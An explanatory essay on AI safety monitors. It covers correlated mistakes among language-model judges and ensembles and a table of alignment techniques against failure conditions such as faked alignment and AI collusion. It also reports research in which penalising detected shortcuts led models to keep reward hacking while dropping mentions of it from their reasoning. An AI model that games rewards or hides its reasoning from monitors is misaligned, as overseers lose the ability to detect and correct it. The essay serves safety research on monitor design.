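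Nine models then judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B scored a smaller Qwen model at 71 percent and a Llama model at 67 percent, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51 percent to 41. The link between similarity and score remained for every judge after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

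Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the tests were mostly exam questions. If the trend has continued, today's models make even more similar mistakes. A monitor that answers a different question from the agent's, such as whether a payment matches an invoice, might share fewer of the agent's mistakes. Goel and colleagues also caution that the correlation they found does not show that similarity causes the bias.

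Adding more models to a learned safety layer doesn't necessarily make it more reliable, because the models can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, among 15 models tested on Colombian law, those that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and failed independently, their majority would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

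Letting any one of the 15 models block an action would catch more mistakes, since at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but it would also block more safe actions. If each of 15 monitors wrongly objected to 3 percent of safe actions, independently of the others, together they would block about 37 percent of safe actions.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

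Some developers hope to achieve a high level of safety by combining several imperfect techniques. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for weaknesses that such techniques share, because a combination of techniques fails if one condition defeats all of them.

Dung and Mai considered seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. Three are close to current practice: training on people's ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and letting a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the activity inside a model that is linked to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and the results are used to train a stronger system. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and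 predicts but does not pursue goals.

For each technique, they asked whether each of seven conditions could plausibly defeat it, using published research and their own reasoning. Counting the entries in their table gives:

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | 6 | 0 |
| AI abilities jump suddenly or become extreme | 4 | 1 |
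| The model learns early to pretend to be aligned | 4 | 0 |
| Training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour in many areas | 4 | 0 |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
| Several AI systems work together against their overseers | 3 | 1 |
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |

The three techniques closest to current practice share the first five failure conditions, so combining them may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better because only the first condition could make both fail. However, nobody has shown that the two work together in a leading model.

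Readers can't derive a failure probability from the table, because two techniques may share a weakness and still fail on different occasions, and the entries don't show how likely each condition is. Some entries are also debatable. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to the third and sixth conditions, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. They call the analysis exploratory and recommend experiments. They also left out monitoring during operation, so their results are about how developers train a model and apply only by analogy to the safety layer around it.

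### Training against the monitor

Two components that start out different can lose their independence during training. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search that text for signs of a shortcut, such as passing the tests without doing the task. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI research from 2025 in which a monitor with access only to a model's actions caught one such shortcut in 60 percent of cases, while a monitor that also had access to the reasoning caught it in 95 percent.

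Now suppose that training penalises every shortcut the monitor detects. The average penalty is proportional to

P(shortcut) × P(detected, given a shortcut)

Training can lower the rate of detected misbehavior either by making the model misbehave less or by making the monitor miss more of its misbehavior. In the OpenAI research, penalizing the model's reasoning reduced shortcuts but did not end them, and the model stopped mentioning them.

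Something similar happened by accident at Google, which Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published as part of an account of the company's safety work. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also fell on the written reasoning. Over the run:

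- Terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26 percent more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions track the real number, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have missed about four times as many shortcuts at the end as at the start, while a count of mentions alone would have shown a large improvement.

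In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty reduced mentions, though it comes from only one pair of runs.

In Hamilton and colleagues' spacecraft experiments, a small penalty each time the safety layer intervened almost eliminated rule-breaking, even after they removed the layer. The layer measured position and speed, so the agent could avoid the penalty only by flying differently. A language model writes the text that its monitor reads, so it can avoid the penalty by changing that text. A penalty is therefore much safer when the monitor measures the outcome directly.

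Developers can protect the monitor by keeping its judgements out of training and using them only in operation. This protection is weaker if they also use the monitor to choose between versions of the model, because repeatedly keeping the version with the fewest alarms favours both models that behave well and models whose mistakes the monitor misses.

### The bitter lesson

The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods using more and more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge, for example in chess, Go and speech recognition. Applied to safety layers, his argument suggests that learned monitors will eventually outperform designed ones, and that hand-written rules are at best a temporary solution.

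The opposing view is that a safety layer is valuable because it fails in different cases from the controller, so its average performance is the wrong measure. Suppose a learned monitor misses 1 percent of dangerous actions in a general test, but 30 percent of the ones this controller proposes, because the two share blind spots. A designed monitor that misses 10 percent of both would let through a third as many of this controller's dangerous actions, although it missed ten times as many in the test. If more computation reduced the learned monitor's miss rate on this controller from 30 percent to 5, the learned monitor would be the better choice despite the shared blind spots.

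The switching experiments only partly support Sutton's side. Learned switches beat designed ones, but the drone's switch relied on hand-picked variables and a hand-written rule to get started. Both studies used conventional main controllers, so they could not show whether a learned switch tends to fail in the same situations as a learned controller.

In He and Yu's tests on cloud servers, a panel of different language models did far better than fixed rules that had less information. Most of the improvement came from mixing models, since a panel of copies of one model did much worse.

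The studies of language models are harder to reconcile with the view that computation is enough, because the more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike. Goel and colleagues also found that when a weaker model supervised a stronger one, the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. The Google run shows that further training can make a monitor less useful if the training rewards the model for avoiding detection.

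For harms that engineers can define exactly, such as leaving a box of airspace or exceeding a payment cap, a verified check should make the final decision. More computation can't improve on a check that is already correct, though a learned layer in front of it can reduce how often it has to intervene.

For harms that nobody can define exactly, a learned monitor is often the only automatic option. Developers should choose the monitor based on how well it catches the controller's own mistakes rather than its score on a general test. If it caught 300 out of 300 representative mistakes, they could be 95 percent confident that it misses less than about 1 percent of such mistakes. They would have to collect new mistakes after retraining either the controller or the monitor.
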